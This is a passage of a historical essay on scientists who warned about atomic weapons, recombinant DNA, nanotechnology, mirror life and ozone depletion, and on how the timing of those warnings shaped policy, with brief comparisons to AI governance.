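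The Franck Report came late, after the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation. If Franck had finished it in May, the committee would have had to consider a demonstration before deciding, although its scientific advisers would probably have given the same answer. An earlier date would have helped Szilard's petition less, because Groves could delay any document that a project scientist wrote, and Szilard could not legally appeal to newspapers or Congress.

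Access alone would not have been enough either. The four advisers, who had Stimson's attention, recommended that the government talk to its allies about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman did no more than mention a powerful new weapon to Stalin.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, discusses a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis that concludes from these failures that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ...". Langosco applies the history to AI, whose leading researchers may also find that their opinions do not determine how companies and governments use it, but accepts only the weaker conclusion that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. The events of the following autumn fit this weaker conclusion better, because scientists with no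 official position stopped a bill that the president had asked Congress to pass.

### The campaign for civilian control, 1945 to 1946

Hiroshima revealed the bomb's existence but did not make the public sympathetic to the scientists' worries. In polls taken days afterwards, more than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021, *Once More Into the Breach*). The War Department asked the scientists to show "the greatest possible reserve", and for two months most of them did. The best step-by-step account here is Drueding (2004), *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement.

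On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had written. It would have put nuclear research and materials under a part-time commission with a powerful administrator, who could be a military officer. It set prison terms of up to 30 years for passing on secrets with intent to harm the country. May's committee heard witnesses for a single day, 9 October, and all of them supported the bill.

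Szilard brought copies to Chicago at about the same time, and the laboratory's scientists met that evening. Within a week several of them were working from a Washington hotel. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence sent a telegram supporting the bill, which split the project's famous leaders from its mostly young staff. The split reflected the scientists' wartime experience. Those at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the army had kept each group ignorant of the others' work, were the most hostile to military control. Those at Los Alamos had talked freely among themselves and were more willing to trust Oppenheimer.

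May relented and held another day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard testified. By the end of the month, representatives of the main laboratories had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, among the scientists' supporters. Truman withdrew his backing, and by December the bill was dead in the Senate.

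After his committee had spent weeks learning physics from the scientists, Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative bill with a full-time civilian commission. The bill was doing well until 16 February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained information about the bomb. Letters to Congress supporting it dwindled almost overnight. Groves blamed "irresponsible scientists" for leaks, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed an amendment giving a military board a say in the commission's work. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won General Eisenhower's support and negotiated a weaker version of the amendment.

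Rabinowitch meanwhile asked the army to declassify the Franck Report, so the campaign could show that scientists had foreseen these problems. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors cut several passages with no technical content. They crossed out one line so heavily that Wellerstein took years to decipher it. It seems to express the fear that other nations would regard the United States as "a nascent Germany". The censored report reached the public in May 1946, too late for its original purpose but in time for the vote on McMahon's bill.

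The House passed the bill in July with 71 amendments, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The scientists had to accept wide powers for the FBI and the death penalty for some leaks, but they kept soldiers off the commission.

A difference of weeks probably mattered. If the scientists had kept quiet for another month, May might well have got his bill through the House after a single day of friendly testimony. Congress would have treated them as suspects if the spy story had broken in October instead of February. They were also lucky to have something to oppose, because they could unite against military control before they had agreed on a detailed alternative.

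Their victory did little to reduce the danger that had brought them into politics. According to Gwynne's *When Physics Faced the Darkest Part of Reality*, the civilian commission oversaw development of the hydrogen bomb, and the armed forces gained control of the arsenal in the mid-1950s.

### The failure of international control

Most of the scientists cared more about international control, and for a few months it was American policy. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and Acheson appointed a panel under David Lilienthal that included Oppenheimer. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended an international authority that would itself carry out the dangerous work, from mining uranium onwards, and leave safer uses to individual countries. The plan relied more on openness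 and cooperation than on punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto.

Baruch told the delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) recalls the speech as the start of a revolutionary plan that failed. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the offer to the Soviets as intrusive inspections in exchange for a "pinky promise" of later disarmament. Soviet diplomats demanded a rewrite. The talks were deadlocked by the spring of 1948, and the Soviet nuclear test in 1949 ended any remaining hope of agreement.

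*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other technologies. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* names two conditions that help radical proposals become official policy: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. Both existed in 1946, which made it a good time to propose international control. Yet according to a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Langosco quotes in reply to a commenter, even much better policymaking would probably not have saved international control without "radically different historical circumstances".

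Bohr's memorandum suggests the objection that 1946 was already too late. The Americans made their offer after destroying two cities and while they alone had the bomb, so it looked coercive. Von Hippel adds that Stalin gave his own programme top priority only after Hiroshima, telling its leaders that "the balance has been destroyed". Delay may therefore have made a bad offer worse. But an offer in 1944 would still have required foreign inspections of a closed country, and Bohr knew how hard those would be for Stalin to accept.

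The scientists also had no way to put pressure on Stalin. A thousand letters from voters might worry a member of Congress, but no one could organise a similar campaign in Moscow. According to Drueding, the scientists wanted international control more than any other goal, but it was also the one they least understood how to pursue.

Their movement ended before they could try again. Public interest fell and many members went back to research. After Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union, the FBI put scientists who favoured arms control under heavy surveillance. Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which had set out to raise $1 million for public education, closed in 1951.

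### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The wind carried its fallout in an unexpected direction, over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The government concealed what had happened to the islanders, but the boat's crew returned home with radiation sickness, and one of them died. Nuclear testing became a public issue around the world.

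Evidence that distant populations were at risk took longer to collect. High-yield tests threw radioactive material into the stratosphere, from which it drifted down over the whole planet. Volunteers in St Louis eventually gathered 320,000 baby teeth, in which researchers easily detected strontium-90, a fission product that the body takes up much as it does calcium. The American chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov both studied carbon-14, which the tests also created and which stays radioactive for thousands of years. They estimated that it would eventually seriously harm the health of millions of people.

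Pauling and his allies started a petition against testing in 1957 and submitted it to the United Nations in January 1958. About 11,000 scientists eventually signed. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned him and asked whether Communists had helped.

Other scientists, led by Teller, replied that such small doses did negligible harm. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, writes that researchers have still not settled the question. Each person's extra dose might be far below natural background radiation, so Pauling's total depended on adding up tiny risks across the whole population. Weart adds that both camps agreed the real issue was preventing a nuclear war, which Pauling wanted to do by slowing weapons development and Teller by improving deterrence. Fallout gave Pauling a way to interest parents in a weapons treaty, much as today's organisers hope to reach people through concerns about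 jobs and children.

Sakharov, an insider, told Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at a meeting in 1961 that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war, Khrushchev and Kennedy agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground.

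The treaty was limited to what the two governments could verify and were willing to give up. Each could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory, but they had failed to agree on inspections for underground ones. The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race, and both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Gwynne gives the St Louis biologist Barry Commoner too much credit by saying that his lobbying "led to" the treaty. Mian and colleagues more carefully say that scientists gave technical support to a public that already wanted the tests to end.

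Weart describes two side effects. First, scientists in general lost some of their reputation for standing above politics. Many people on the left came to see Teller's side as tools of the militarists, and many on the right saw Pauling's as dupes of the Communists. Second, the public came to regard radioactivity as uniquely evil. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who had supported the test ban, used the argument about low doses against civilian reactors, and governments eventually limited radioactive emissions far more strictly than comparably dangerous pollution from coal.

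A later dispute over missile defence shows more clearly what public attention can add. In 1967 President Johnson decided to build defences against ballistic missiles, although his science advisers told him that an enemy could easily defeat them. When the Defense Department chose sites for nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and other cities, residents protested. Two senior government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, set out the technical objections in *Scientific American*, and Congress, which now had angry constituents, took an interest. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote to get money for the first sites through the Senate, and in 1972 he signed a treaty that severely limited such defences. The advisers' case had hardly changed since 1967. But some of them lost their advisory positions for making it in public,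 because Nixon disbanded the president's science committee after members opposed him.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill much of the Northern Hemisphere for months after a nuclear war. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December. Sagan had already described the results on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers to millions of homes. About a hundred scientists had discussed the work at a closed meeting that spring, but most experts could not yet check the paper when the public first heard the results.

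The publicity worked in the short run. Mian and colleagues credit Sagan and others with alerting the world to the danger when a large movement was already calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons. But the publicity also gave opponents a reason to treat the theory of nuclear winter as propaganda. When more detailed climate models predicted a milder cooling, critics presented this ordinary scientific correction as evidence that the theory had been a political stunt. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

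It is uncertain how much of this was due to *Parade*. The early model was crude, so later models would have revised its results no matter where Sagan had published first. Defenders of the superpowers' arsenals would have attacked him anyway, because he argued for cutting those arsenals to a small fraction of their size. In 1985 the Defense Department accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and concluded that this strengthened the case for its existing policies, including President Reagan's planned missile shield.

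Still, Sagan could have avoided one of the complaints by waiting less than eight weeks for *Science* to publish. The delay would not have affected any vote or treaty.

### What timing can explain

The two campaigns of 1946 offer the clearest comparison. The same scientists, equally famous and free to speak in both, won civilian control of atomic energy at home but failed to win international control. The size of each request and who had to grant it can explain the different results, but timing and secrecy cannot. Congress had to choose between two ways of running a new agency, while Stalin would have had to give up either his bomb programme or the secrecy on which his government depended.

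That comparison also weakens the usual explanation of Bohr's failure, which is secrecy. Secrecy did hurt him, because hardly anyone who knew about the bomb was free to support him or correct Bush's misunderstanding. But international control failed again once everybody could discuss it. Secrecy explains the failure of Szilard's petition much better, because his request was fairly modest and the army kept it from the person who could grant it.

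Timing mostly explains the defeat of the May-Johnson bill and the limits on missile defence, and it helps to explain the test ban. Khrushchev rejected limits on testing in 1961 and accepted them in 1963, so something other than the scientists' arguments had changed. In each case a government had a decision to make, and an outside event had made people pay attention. The scientists had an argument ready and were willing to make it in public.

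Acting early in the technology's development helped much less than acting before a political decision. Bohr raised his concerns before anyone had built a bomb, but without success. The young physicists of October 1945 started after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they defeated the War Department because they reached Washington before the House voted.

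## Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and mirror life: warnings before any harm

When the atomic scientists went to Congress in 1945, two cities had already been destroyed. The molecular biologists who raised the alarm about genetic engineering in 1974 did so before anyone had been harmed, as did Eric Drexler, the American engineer who warned about self-copying molecular machines in 1986, and the 38 scientists who warned in 2024 about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. All of them spoke at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is still easy to steer. The biologists had national rules within two years. Drexler's field lost its place in the government programme that made nanotechnology famous. The mirror life scientists have persuaded several funders, but so far they have secured promises rather than binding rules.

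### The moratorium of 1974

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids about his work with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had cut and rejoined pieces of DNA and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Some listeners realised that a researcher could use the same method to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The participants voted by a large majority to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, but by only 48 to 42 to make the request public.

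The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off an experiment of this kind after colleagues objected. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974), his committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee did not ask anyone to stop putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but warned that such work "should not be undertaken lightly".

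Berg's group admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the moratorium would hold back some worthwhile experiments. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The moratorium was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, which was a clearer end point than Karnofsky and Muehlhauser ever set for their own waiting.

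Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found the closest precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Boyer and Cohen, the two men best placed to do the experiments, agreed not to when they signed Berg's letter. Cohen also supplied other laboratories with the plasmid, a small ring of DNA, needed for the technique. He made them promise not to use it for the riskiest work or pass it on.

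### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

About 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Many of the scientists disliked the idea of restrictions. On the third evening the lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory worker or neighbour fell ill, and the scientists began to take the matter more seriously. The next day the participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards that depended on the risk.

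The safeguards were physical and biological. Physical containment meant equipment and buildings, from ordinary good practice to airtight laboratories. Berg's *Summary Statement* of the conference gave more weight to biological barriers, which were bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses that could grow only in particular hosts. The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and judged a few too dangerous to do with the containment then available. They also expected to re-examine how they matched risks to precautions "from time to time".

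The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Stronger containment of one kind could make up for weaker containment of the other. For example, cloning random pieces of primate DNA required either P4 facilities with moderately weakened bacteria (EK2) or P3 facilities with the most thoroughly tested ones (EK3). The requirements for primate DNA were strict because any virus hidden in it was more likely to infect people. Universities that broke the rules could lose their NIH grants, but private companies did not have to follow the rules.

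The organisers got agreement partly by keeping subjects off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of Berg's co-signatories, told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the alteration of human genes. Berg later defended the decision by saying that safety was the urgent question and time was short. He was probably right that a meeting on the ethics of altering people would not have produced containment rules in four days. But the choice of subject also determined who counted as an expert. Microbiologists are the right people to judge whether a bacterium can survive in a sewer, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should alter a child's genes.

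### Cambridge and Congress

People outside the profession soon asked for a say. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and two of its own biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university, opened a public hearing the day the NIH issued its guidelines. In July the city council asked for a pause in P3 and P4 work.

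The council then appointed a review board, mostly residents with no background in the research. The board heard scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, such as further testing of the bacteria and monitoring of laboratory staff. The council made this law in February with an ordinance that, unlike the federal guidelines, also covered private companies.

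A panel of ordinary residents took half a year to reach nearly the same conclusion as the specialists, though many scientists had feared that the public would panic. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, came to Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. Its universities were surely the bigger attraction, but companies also knew what rules they would face there.

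Congress made much less progress, though its members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with a majority of members from outside the research. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation to the health department and limit the power of cities and states to go further. The dispute over state and local power returned in the 2025 fight over state AI laws. Ray Thornton, who chaired the House Subcommittee on Science, Research, and Technology, held hearings on how regulation might affect science.

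The biologists who had asked for caution in 1974 now lobbied against legislation, citing new and more reassuring evidence. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. Cohen and a colleague reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside the cell, which suggested that similar recombination had long occurred in nature. Kennedy dropped his bill that September, and another attempt in the House failed in 1978.

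Congress might have passed a law if it had taken up the subject a year earlier, when there was less evidence. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the scientists also oversold their findings, since results about one feeble strain could not show that every use of the technique was safe. The lobbyists may have overstated their case, but later experiments mostly supported them. In 1979, for instance, NIH researchers reported that the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, once inserted into *E. coli*, was far less infectious than the virus itself. Their work, much of it done under the strictest containment, tested the kind of hazard that had worried Berg's group.

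The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the start of 1979 and added more members of the public to its advisory committee. After further revisions in the early 1980s, most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar see a profession that paused its research, checked the risks and resumed. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and scientists lost only a few years on a small number of experiments. The rules could also be loosened as knowledge improved, which was easier because they were NIH guidelines that the agency could revise without going back to Congress. The biologists also had some luck with their organism. *E. coli* may have been "the best-understood species in the world, man included", in the words of Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, so they could test their fears within a few years.

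The good safety record does not prove that the precautions prevented any harm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the alarm was foolish. He complained that his colleagues were holding up research over "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", as Zadeh recalls in *The Doomsday Organism*, and said he would rather eat recombinant bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog. But Watson was judging with hindsight. In 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later reassured people, and finding out whether the research was safe justified a delay of months.

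Kennedy made the opposite criticism in 1975, saying that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Their restraint also reduced the pressure for a law. In Britain, by contrast, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, set up in 1976, included trade unionists and members who represented the public, and research carried on.

The subjects the organisers had left out came up again later. The 1976 guidelines prohibited the release of recombinant organisms into the environment. When the NIH later approved a trial of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the trial because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. The trial did not go ahead until 1987. An earlier public discussion might not have satisfied Rifkin, but it would have given the NIH a better answer for the judge.

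Both readings can be right because they concern different aims. The moratorium and guidelines were a sensible way to deal with an uncertain laboratory hazard but a poor way to decide what society wanted from genetic engineering, a question Berg's group had never really tried to settle.

### Drexler and molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by positioning individual atoms. Some could also build copies of themselves. Drexler expected assemblers to bring cheap goods and cures for disease, but he warned that self-copying ones could get out of control, spread like pollen and destroy the living world, a danger he and others called "grey goo". He was at least as worried that a government would use assemblers to conquer or control people.

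Drexler wanted democracies to lead the research and develop defences. He opposed a moratorium because he thought that someone else would then build assemblers first. He and Christine Peterson set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for the technology, and in 1992 he testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. By 2000 the institute had drafted safety guidelines, partly inspired by those for recombinant DNA, that would forbid machines able to copy themselves in the wild, though no laboratory could build such a machine at the time.

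Politicians and the wider public paid attention to nanotechnology around 2000. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress for nearly $500 million to fund it. In April Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy had learned about assemblers from Drexler's book and concluded that humanity should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a murderous swarm of tiny machines, then spread the fear to people who didn't read *Wired*.

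Nanotechnology researchers who worked on coatings, catalysts and electronics did not welcome the attention. Their most prominent spokesman, Richard Smalley, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler could not work. To control a chemical reaction, it would have to hold every nearby atom, and there was no room for so many "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would stick to the atoms they were moving.

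Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, so he thought Smalley had refuted a machine that nobody had proposed. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, already assemble molecules with great precision. Smalley answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 that enzymes need water and can make only a limited range of materials. He ended by complaining that Drexler and his allies had "scared our children".

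That same week President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version would have paid for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's idea, was feasible. The final text instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a different and uncontroversial branch of chemistry. Drexler's supporters blamed industry lobbyists who did not want investors to associate their products with grey goo.

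Drexler may have lost his place because of his warnings, and Smalley's own history gives this some support. Smalley wrote in the same exchange that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had first drawn him to nanotechnology, so he had not always regarded Drexler as a menace. Companies and government scientists also had a financial reason to keep their distance once the public connected the word "nanotechnology" with the end of the world.

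But Drexler's field would have struggled for money even if he had stayed silent. Before Joy's article appeared, the government's planners had already defined nanotechnology by size, which let in thousands of chemists and physicists who had no interest in assemblers. Drexler also had only calculations as evidence, and no device to show. In 2006 a National Research Council committee found that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and suggested funding experiments to find out.

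The warnings probably turned indifference into hostility, and the most lurid did the most damage. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, wrote that factories based on molecular machines would not need self-copying devices that could multiply out of control. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", which by then was the one thing most people knew about his work.

### The mirror life warning

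Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite form of every one of these molecules. Scientists might one day build one, though it could not evolve from existing life.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues against creating mirror bacteria. An immune system recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins resist the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins and often fail to trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered the body through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It would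 have less food because many nutrients have the wrong handedness, but *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have none. Even slow-growing mirror bacteria could reach a huge population if few of them died. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The scientists considered making mirror bacteria dependent on a chemical that exists only in the laboratory. But bacteria evolve, people make mistakes, and another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they were safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on mirror molecules themselves, which may be useful as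 long-lasting drugs.

Biologists published a warning about mirror life in 1992, but it had little effect. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The same year, Open Philanthropy started paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including mirror life (Ornes, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Kate Adamala, a biochemist on the NSF-funded team, gradually changed her mind and became the lead author of a later warning. The group behind that warning discussed the danger mostly in private until it had a 299-page technical report, and it briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists a few weeks before publication. It therefore consulted experts first, and still went public at least ten years before anyone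 could build the organism.

Officials have responded favorably. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life, according to Zadeh. In February 2026, a joint declaration by American and Chinese arms-control groups said that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI, 2026). WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The British government has promised to work on the risk, including through international discussions (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, went furthest, recommending a precautionary global moratorium.

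Little of this is binding. Ireland reports that several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In 2026, experts on a panel in Geneva were still debating what to forbid, and one of them argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*). Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist, told Zadeh that a real halt needs "something with teeth", and that funders and journals could provide it by refusing to fund or publish the work.

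The public has barely noticed the warnings about mirror life. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who was horrified when she first heard of the danger, expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. Even at a synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a panel on mirror life had heard of it only briefly or not at all. Public indifference may have helped so far, because scientists could change their position without a political fight, but it will be less useful if they ever need legislators to stop someone who disagrees.

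Some scientists disagree. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones for food. In *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he told Scientific American that he doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. One expert interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) gave the threat no weight because no one had come close to making such an organism. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, worries that biosecurity specialists are becoming the boy who cried wolf.

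The objection about food is scientific, and researchers can test parts of it without building anything dangerous. Biosecurity specialists in London have listed experiments on whether immune systems would recognise mirror molecules, the weakest part of the evidence. The objection about distance is less persuasive, because a ban is least disruptive before anyone has a project to lose. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe told Ireland that many people think it is too early to act. She asked what signs would show that it no longer was, and nobody seems to have answered her.

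### Control, laboratories and money

Berg's committee had more control over its technology than Drexler or the mirror life group had over theirs. Some of its members had invented the method, only a few laboratories could use it in 1974, and most of the American ones depended on NIH money. The members could announce a moratorium and begin observing it the same day. Drexler had no work to halt, because no laboratory had an assembler, and he could not influence the laboratories that were about to receive the government's nanotechnology money. The mirror life group includes people who had meant to build mirror cells. When they changed their minds, projects shrank or ended, and as of July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to build one (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

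Restraint became harder as money arrived. There was almost no biotechnology industry at the time of Asilomar. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, in April 1976. Early the next year, scientists at his university who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again with an approved plasmid, but competition had strained the new rules in less than a year. In Drexler's case, the money was there from the moment politicians became interested in nanotechnology, and the people who had it wanted nothing to do with him.

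The mirror life group has had an easy task so far because nobody expects to get rich from a mirror bacterium, but mirror drugs could be profitable. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, has spent a decade trying to build a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins for medicine far more cheaply. It would also be a big step towards a living mirror cell. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the usual estimate that such a cell is 10 to 30 years away. Some scientists want to forbid building one, while Zhu has warned against hasty bans. Scientists have not agreed to give up the mirror ribosome, which would be the first valuable thing they had to forgo.

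AI safety researchers have often wanted a conference like Asilomar. But few of them ran a leading laboratory, and by 2023 billions of dollars were at stake. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in an open letter that March, none of the leading companies stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company in July.

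## Ozone, climate and AI: what makes a technical risk partisan

In the summer of 1974, while Paul Berg's committee was asking biologists to postpone certain experiments, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, challenged an established industry. They had worked out that the gases in ordinary spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and within three months they wanted a ban. Their campaign is a useful test of the common fear that when scientists enter politics, one party will adopt their cause and the other will therefore reject it. That happened to climate change in the United States but mostly not to ozone, although the ozone chemists asked for a law much sooner.

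### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and as the propellant in spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them. Molina and Rowland calculated in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), passes it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, and with less ozone overhead, more people would get skin cancer.

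At a chemistry conference that September, the two men called for an end to CFC releases. They had no measurements showing that the ozone layer had thinned, and the industry exploited this. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health, and argued that regulation before then would be premature. An aerosol trade magazine printed a suggestion that the KGB was behind the criticism.

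Consumers started buying fewer aerosols before the federal government acted. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax gave up CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban. The National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory in September 1976. It advised waiting up to two years before regulating, but officials in Gerald Ford's Republican administration announced a phase-out within weeks. Jimmy Carter's Democratic administration completed the rules in March 1978, banning CFCs from nearly all spray cans.

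CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because cheap substitutes existed. Replacing them in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam was harder, and in 1980 the companies formed a lobbying group to resist further limits. Ronald Reagan's first environmental officials had little interest in the subject. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third. The following year, the lobbying group backed international limits. DuPont expected that it could sell more expensive substitutes if a treaty stopped its competitors from selling CFCs.

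Some of Reagan's officials still objected. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred that people wear hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule helped supporters of a treaty. Reagan approved a strong negotiating position, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0, and later amendments turned the cut into a full phase-out.

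Some Republicans later tried to make ozone a partisan issue. President George H. W. Bush mocked Al Gore as "Ozone Man" during the 1992 election campaign, and in 1995 Representative Tom DeLay tried to repeal the American phase-out. DeLay failed. The largest companies affected had already invested in substitutes, so they had no reason to help him.

### Climate before and after 1989

Scientists were much slower to ask for laws about climate change. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. The only remedy they discussed was to scatter reflective particles over the oceans. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The foreword to its report included a warning that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until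 it is too late", but the panel proposed no policy.

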